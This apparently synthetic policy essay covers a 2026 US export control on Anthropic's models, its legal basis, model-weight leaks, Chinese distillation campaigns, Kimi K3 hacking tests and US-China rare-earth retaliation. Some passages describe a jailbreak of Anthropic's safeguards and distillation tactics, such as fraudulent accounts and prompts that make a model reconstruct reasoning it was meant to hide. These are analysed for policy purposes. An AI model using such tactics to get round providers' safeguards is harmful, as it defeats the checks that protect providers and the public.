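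Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the control, which made the denial harder to believe, but nobody has produced evidence that the dispute led to the letter.

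### Why everybody lost access

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the control, points out that customers register with an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. Even a perfect check at login would not have stopped an American from sending the model's answers to someone abroad.

The licence process made matters worse because BIS designed individual licences for identifiable shipments and buyers, while Anthropic said it was withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users.

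The letter kept the two models from Chinese and Russian military intelligence only by denying them to everyone. Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and a spy who could evade that ban could probably have evaded a nationality check too. The shutdown was harder to evade, but it also cut off American businesses, allied governments and the security teams using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems. Rozenshtein warned that restricting the models' weights alone could have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problem that worried the government. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found the move "baffling" from an administration that was loosening chip controls on China.

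### How Commerce lifted the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but later resumed.

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time.

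The second letter was much easier to comply with because Anthropic could check whether a customer was on a list and no longer had to ask each person's nationality. But this only worked for a model with a few hundred institutional users, and Fable 5 remained under export control until Lutnick's third letter four days later.

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence for all foreign persons and all destinations | Same |
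| 26 June | Same, except for listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in the third letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

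The company said it would give government testers early access to models that advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards too. It would also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

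According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate on 12 June.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the four proposed criteria is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow. Amazon's finding would score low on that criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials and Anthropic had no such scale on 12 June, so they argued about whether the jailbreak was serious without a shared definition of "serious".

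Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane represented a company that sued over the first letter, so it is not neutral, but its objection follows from the sentence it quotes.

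### Is using a model an export?

One of the two legal provisions Commerce cited in the first letter was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had followed the section's interagency and public notice process before it identified the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what entitled it to skip it.

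The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd to use a rule about a few countries to restrict every foreigner. Commerce could reply that the provision covers diversion, and that a user in Canada might pass the model's answers to China. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear, but knows of no precedent for applying the provision to the whole world.

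Both provisions apply only if somebody exports or transfers an item that the EAR covers. The clearest candidate is the models' weights. In June 2026 the regulations still had an entry for model weights, left over from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, but Commerce did not cite it in the letter. The entry would not have helped much anyway, because Fable 5's users never receive its weights. They send questions to the servers that hold the weights and get back answers.

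Commerce instead treated the model itself as "technology". The EAR defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified that other item.

#### What counts as a release

If the model is technology, the legal test for foreign users inside the United States is whether Anthropic has "released" that technology to them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with that person in speech or writing.

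When a foreign researcher at Anthropic works directly with the weights, that probably counts as a release of technology. A Fable 5 customer sees no weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule, which *Harvard Law Review* cites, that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own foreign researchers, who were among the first people Commerce exempted.

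#### The cloud opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's advisory opinions on cloud services also count against the letter. In the first, from 2009, the bureau reasoned that a company renting out computing power was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" and so had no duty to ask about its customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not check in 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a second opinion, from 2011, found that a cloud provider needed no deemed export licences for the foreign administrators who ran its systems.

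The third opinion fits an AI model best, because it deals with customers who use the provider's own program over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that the provider exports no software, since the customer only sends data to a server and gets processed data back. DeButts (2014) thought this opinion completed the legal guidance for companies selling cloud software abroad.

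However, one sentence in the opinion helps Commerce. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", and Commerce called Anthropic's models technology. The 2009 opinion also warned that sending a user non-public instructions or technical advice could be an export. Neither opinion covers a program that writes technical advice in reply to a question, but both make it hard to argue that logging in is enough to count as an export.

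#### Object code and distillation

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software turns it into object code, which computers run. The deemed export rule covers the release of source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code.

*Harvard Law Review* uses this exclusion to answer an argument Commerce might make about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Commerce could argue that access to Fable 5 amounts to a slow release of the model, because a foreign laboratory that collects enough of its answers could reproduce some of its abilities. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But a determined user can also recover something valuable from object code, and BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.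 The distillation argument also supports a limit on bulk use better than it supports a ban on even a single question from a customer in Toronto.

#### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers might themselves be technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer, whether or not it reveals the weights.

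This is probably the government's best argument, but it supports a much narrower control than the one Lutnick imposed. It could justify requiring a licence for particular kinds of answers to particular users. Lutnick named no kinds of answers and required a licence for the models as a whole, which covered a foreign lawyer's contract summary as well as a hacker's code. Commerce could say that banning everything was the only safe precaution while the safeguards were unreliable, but the legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

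#### Other ways in and out

Anthropic had a possible defence, because the EAR does not cover software or technology that is already "published". *Harvard Law Review* suggests this might have exempted Fable 5. The argument looks weak, because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 and kept the weights secret. Under section 734.7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, published technology must be available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

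The government could have tried sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of a letter requiring one company to get a licence.

Legal experts disagreed about how weak the government's position was. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the letter's legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before the text became public and doubted that remote use was an export. The House's January vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that most members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

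### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued over the directive in Washington on 23 June, before Anthropic did. The company makes software for drafting and managing legal cases. It was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to strike down the directive and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

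Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Its broader argument relied on the major questions doctrine, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on the doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion also told the court that losing the model was making it less viable as a business.

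Legion sued eleven days into the shutdown, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. No judge ruled on the case. A control this short is difficult to challenge because the government can withdraw it before a court rules on the merits and still threaten to bring it back.

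### Kessler's defence, and the next model

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Jassy's warning had prompted it. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI handled such assessments.

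His answer is hard to reconcile with the timing. Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. Officials have not publicly confirmed any approval. If they had already assessed the model, the main new fact between 9 and 12 June was Amazon's report. CAISI could have checked that report overnight, but Kessler did not indicate what it had found, and in late July Rasser still listed outside validation of the jailbreak as an unknown.

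Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the process in the President's June executive order. That order set up voluntary reviews before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. It called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release in the following weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". No one has reported a letter requiring OpenAI to limit the release. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with the events had told Axios that the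 Anthropic letter amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI's decision fits that description, although the company may also have had its own reasons to be careful.

Accounts of the episode up to late July mention no second letter of this kind to a model developer. Such letters are private, though, and the June letter became public only because Anthropic announced it and journalists obtained copies.

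## Can controls still work once weights, outputs or know-how have escaped?

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic could shut two models down because their weights had never left servers the company controlled. If someone had already posted the weights online, the letter would still have stopped Anthropic from running the models, but anyone with a copy could have kept running them.

Chip controls can survive a fair amount of leakage. If smugglers bring one controlled chip in a hundred to China, Chinese buyers have 1 per cent of the chips, and they have to smuggle again when their next model needs more. A thief who takes one copy of a model's weights has the entire model and can duplicate it at almost no cost. Suppose twenty data centres each hold a copy, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing it in any given year. The chance that all twenty keep it safe for three years is

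0.99^(20 × 3) ≈ 0.55

so the model would escape nearly half the time, although every site looks safe on its own.

A leak ends control over who can have a model, but running the model takes hardware, so a shortage of chips can still limit how much the new owner does with it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece.

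### The exclusion for published material

Technology and software generally fall outside the EAR once they are published, meaning that the public can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. Library books and files on a public website both count as published. Nobody needs an export licence to send such material to China. That is why Chinese engineers can freely use American research papers and American engineers can read DeepSeek's.

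BIS could argue that a model's weights are not published if the developer limits who may redistribute them. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in arguing that every open-weight model qualifies automatically. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone pass copies on, so it easily fits the definition. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so whether they qualify may depend on that licence's terms.

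The exclusion is also only a regulation, and BIS has made exceptions to it. Some published encryption code stays under the EAR until its author notifies the government. Since 2020, certain computer files that direct a machine to make a gun have also stayed under the EAR, even after someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for model weights. It would apply to American developers who were about to publish, but it could not recall a file that thousands of people had already downloaded.

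### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government spent most of the 1990s trying to control software that anyone could copy. It classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or less. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher using spare workstations took eight days to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser.

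Stronger software was already abroad by then. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Officials did not restrict printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code in print. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

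Courts gave mixed answers on whether the government could control the export of encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California held the next year that source code is speech. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint, but withdrew the ruling a few months later to rehear the case. Phil Karn, an engineer, lost in 1996 when he challenged a decision that let him export code in a book but not the same code on a disk. In April 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but left the government some room to regulate it.

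The executive branch eventually relaxed the controls. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction in late 1996. In January 2000, eight and a half years after PGP's release, Commerce let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. It also let people post open source code online if they notified the government. Pressure came from both the lawsuits and software companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors.

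The controls on encryption did delay the use of strong encryption abroad. Most people there used the weak encryption that came with American products, although anyone who cared enough could get PGP. Controls on AI weights start from a stronger position, because a foreign programmer could write good encryption from a textbook but cannot train a leading model from a research paper. The free-speech argument against controls may also be weaker for weights. A court might not treat them as speech, because nobody reads a trillion learned numbers the way programmers read source code to exchange ideas.

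### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Meta sent takedown notices to some of the websites involved, but people were sharing the files directly with one another.

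Within two weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Stanford researchers trained the smallest version on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The training made the small model much better at following instructions, and the researchers put the cost at under $600. Their model, Alpaca, combined one company's weights with another's outputs.

The leak prompted no change in export controls. Two senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had happened, and in July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download. BIS did not control any model's weights until January 2025, and its threshold would have excluded LLaMA by a wide margin. The largest version trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so by the same rule of thumb used for DeepSeek, it took

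6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

which is about 180 times too few.

### Classification 4E091

The January 2025 entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with one-thirtieth of that number. At V3's training speed, DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed four and a half years to reach the threshold.

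The BIS rule, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also covers weights made in a foreign data centre that contains controlled chips, including versions that somebody has since modified. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a warning that cloud companies training such a model for a customer's foreign-owned subsidiary had to consider whether the customer would send the weights overseas.

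Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could hold weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. They had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to specific uses, such as answering questions. For a model of Kimi K3's size at one byte per parameter, that threshold is about 180 kilobytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

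These conditions were probably the most useful part of the control. A company like Anthropic does not want to give its best weights to a Chinese rival, so theft from a poorly guarded site is the more likely danger. A licence requirement adds a criminal charge against the thief, while a limit on data leaving the building might prevent the theft.

The entry would have applied to a developer that moved its weights to an unapproved data centre in India, or to an employee who sent them to Beijing. It did not cover the models' answers, since BIS allowed data-centre operators to keep offering access over a network. It also did not cover anything a developer chose to publish. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that freely available open weights were not controlled.

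The control took effect on 13 January 2025, but no company ever had to obey it because Commerce announced that May that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that the announcement was only the first step towards repeal. BIS deleted the control, 4E091, on 19 November 2026.

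### Trade secrets from TSMC

Know-how about making chips can also escape, though it is harder to use than a file of weights. In July 2025 TSMC told Taiwanese prosecutors that it had found unauthorised access to information about its 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. On 27 August prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, and two TSMC engineers who had allegedly helped him. The prosecutors asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years.

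Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win orders for machines on TSMC's new production lines. In December they also charged the company's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and found no evidence that the information had reached anyone else.

Taiwan could respond under a law it already had. Prosecutors used 2022 amendments to the National Security Act, which punish the theft of "national core key technologies", within two months of TSMC's report. Export controls would have been poorly suited to the case because the alleged beneficiary was an established supplier from a friendly country.

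A Chinese manufacturer with the same documents would learn which settings TSMC had chosen and which approaches had failed. It would still lack the EUV machines TSMC uses and many of the engineers who know how to adjust them. Equipment controls therefore keep much of their value after know-how leaks, just as chip controls keep some after weights leak.

### Distillation as a slow leak

Distillation is the training of a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. It lets a developer copy some of the teacher's abilities without stealing anything from its servers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

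Developers can use just a few thousand outputs from one model to train another further. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated the answers to make a bilingual set of 10,750 examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model.

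Larger campaigns are also hard to spot because they can spread their exchanges across many accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reports. That averages 667 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

American officials had long suspected distillation. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The White House published a memo on the practice in April 2026. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies.

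The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the accusations:

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
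| MiniMax | Collection of reasoning data, and attempts to manipulate Claude Code |
| StepFun | Copying of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also alleged that the companies opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through resellers that stripped out identifying details, and used systems that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one. They said some prompts asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which could reveal steps the provider meant to hide. They added that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had acquired this way.

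The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the companies replied to requests for comment. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at private talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

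The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models is strong, since some describe it in their own papers, but how much it helps them is less clear. The agencies called distillation the core of how the six companies build models, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other factors. The first explanation suits American officials and companies, and the second suits Chinese developers.

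### What anyone did about it

The agencies recommended that AI companies detect suspicious use and share information about it. They also suggested subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web objected that an innocent customer wrongly flagged would get worse answers and have no way to know.

No export control followed at once. In mid-October, nearly 21 months after Sacks's remark, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that BIS had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. A listing would punish a company by cutting it off from controlled goods, but it might not stop the distillation. BIS's cloud opinions suggest that a model's answer is usually not an export, and a company that already uses false accounts would not apply for a licence.

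AI companies acted sooner because they could change their own products. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation in ways that helped them extract reasoning. It also separated its newer models from its older ones.

These defences seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, but one anonymous source is weak evidence. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, which the company says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design.

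### Testing Kimi K3

British and American government tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that closed models still had hacking abilities worth withholding. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the testers measured the gap between Kimi K3 and closed models, and compares Kimi K3 with an earlier open model.

The main test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. A model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

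| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the closed models. This may be because American models often refuse to write attacks, so a distiller has few good examples to collect.

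The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal who cannot get past Anthropic's safeguards may already find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses. A control on closed models matters most against a skilled state agency that could defeat the safeguards. The network test had no active defenders, so it provides little evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

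The closed models' lead may not last long. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the British institute's finding that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk during the year. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new result in which GLM 5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases. This test differs from ExploitBench, so the results are not directly comparable, but the new result makes it risky to assume that the July gap still holds.

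### Do these controls buy time?

The best argument for controls on models and know-how is that delay can be valuable even if the secret eventually gets out. If only trusted companies have the strongest hacking model for a few months, they can use that time to find and fix flaws. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, argued in the April memo that distilled models do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If he is right, a distiller stays behind and has to keep returning for more answers, which gives the provider repeated chances to block it. The provider loses those chances if the weights are published.

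Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that denying access speeds up the loss of America's lead, because customers who fear losing American models turn to Chinese open ones, which Washington cannot switch off. They point out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, where Chinese open models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

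That growth began long before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused most of it, and low prices are an obvious alternative explanation. Z.AI also could not have trained a model overnight, though it could have chosen when to announce one. The argument about trust is stronger, because a foreign hospital or bank that has lost access to a model once has good reason to keep an open one in reserve, unless it worries that Beijing will restrict exports of Chinese models too.

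Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that chip controls alone will fail, but it proposes adding controls instead of dropping them. Governments would limit who may query a powerful model, what they may ask and how often, and would check who rents computing power. These measures would target distillation directly, but they would also require providers to identify their users, which Anthropic could not do in June.

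The Z.AI case suggests that restrictions on outputs can delay a rival by months, at least when the provider enforces them itself. Chips still appear to matter more. Reuters' sources said that the November computing rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. They also said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power.

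Any such delay also gets harder to maintain. Sytsma (2026) models this in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, better hardware and algorithms keep lowering the cost of reproducing it, so more and more groups find it worth having. A control that has to hold back only a few rich laboratories in its first year may later have to hold back hundreds of smaller ones, any of which could publish the weights.

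## What happens when the other side retaliates with controls of its own?

When a government restricts exports to a rival, the rival may restrict something in return. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chip-making equipment. In October 2025 it responded to a new US export control with controls on those metals, and within a month the two governments had agreed to suspend both. The truce was still in force in early December 2026, and it has affected which Chinese companies BIS is willing to act against.

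### The Affiliates Rule

For most of the Entity List's history, a restriction on a company did not extend to its subsidiaries. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025), BIS treated a branch of a listed company as part of that company, even if the branch used another name. A legally separate subsidiary could buy freely unless BIS listed it too. So a listed company could set up a new firm and keep buying through it until officials noticed, and BIS complained that it spent a lot of time publishing rules to add such firms.

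The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register the next day. It automatically covered any foreign company that was at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS added the stakes together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another was covered.

The rule moved much of the work from BIS to exporters. They could no longer rely on the government's screening list, because it did not include the affiliates. If an exporter did not know who owned a customer, it had to find out, apply for a licence or identify an exception that applied. Liability was strict, so BIS could punish an exporter even for a mistake made in good faith. To ease the change, BIS allowed certain transactions with affiliates until 28 November.

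Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a CSIS analysis, put the number of newly covered companies in China alone at about 20,000. By comparison, CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* counts an average of 10 Chinese additions a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, rising to 264 in 2024. Even at the 2024 rate, naming 20,000 companies would take

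20,000 / 264 ≈ 76 years

### China's controls of 9 October

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the most far-reaching of its new controls, applied to goods made outside China as well as inside it. Foreign exporters would need Chinese permission to sell dual-use goods containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths.

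The notice set the threshold at 0.1 per cent of a product's value. A machine worth $1 million would need a Chinese licence if it contained $1,000 worth of the listed materials. The United States has a similar rule for foreign goods with American content, but its usual threshold is 25 per cent.

The control reached AI hardware through the strong magnets in chip-making machines' precision motors and through sputtering targets, which are blocks of material that supply the atoms for coating silicon wafers. China had therefore claimed authority over whether a Taiwanese factory could get parts for the machines that make Nvidia's processors. According to Mayer Brown (2025), MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports for military use and would decide case by case on applications related to advanced chips and AI. The case-by-case category covered logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory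 chips, the equipment for making either, and AI with potential military uses.

MOFCOM also adopted its own 50 per cent ownership rule, covering affiliates of foreign military users and of companies on two Chinese lists. Its spokesperson gave much the same justification as BIS had, pointing to evasion and diversion.

In *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan presents the US Affiliates Rule of 29 September as the start of the dispute, followed by MOFCOM's announcements. Koren and Spicher also describe the Chinese controls as retaliation. The timing and the matching ownership rule support this reading. But MOFCOM probably did not design a worldwide licensing system in ten days, so it may have had the controls ready and waited for an occasion. The US gave it another occasion on 8 October, when the Bureau of Industry and Security added 29 entries to the Entity List, 19 of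 them in China (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025).

China had retaliated even faster before. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, MOFCOM banned exports to the United States of antimony and of gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

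### The truce

Trump responded to the October controls by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "critical software". Officials from both countries met in Kuala Lumpur later that month. Pillsbury, a law firm, says the talks also covered tariffs, port fees and farm purchases. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

On 7 November 2025, China suspended the October controls for a year, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reports. BIS stayed the Affiliates Rule from 10 November, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

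The US suspended the Affiliates Rule after exporters had been complying with it for six weeks, whereas China suspended a licence requirement for foreign-made goods that was not due to start until 1 December. China also kept its April licence requirement for seven rare earths. The US suspension went beyond the dispute with China. Freshfields points out that it applied to affiliates of listed companies everywhere, so BIS also loosened its controls on the affiliates of listed Russian and Iranian companies, though sanctions still covered some of them.

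Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes that the Affiliates Rule would return automatically when the year ended. In September 2026 the two sides held another round of talks in New York and Washington, and in November they extended their suspensions by two months.

| Suspended measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare earth controls of October 2025 | January 2027 |
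| Chinese export controls on 16 US organisations | About 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese restrictions on 11 US organisations on its "unreliable entity list" | About 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 27 January 2027 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its extension on 5 November, four days before the rule would have returned, and did not consider the public comments on the rule itself. China announced its first extensions on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The extension for gallium and the other metals followed on 24 November. China kept its separate ban on dual-use exports to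 US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

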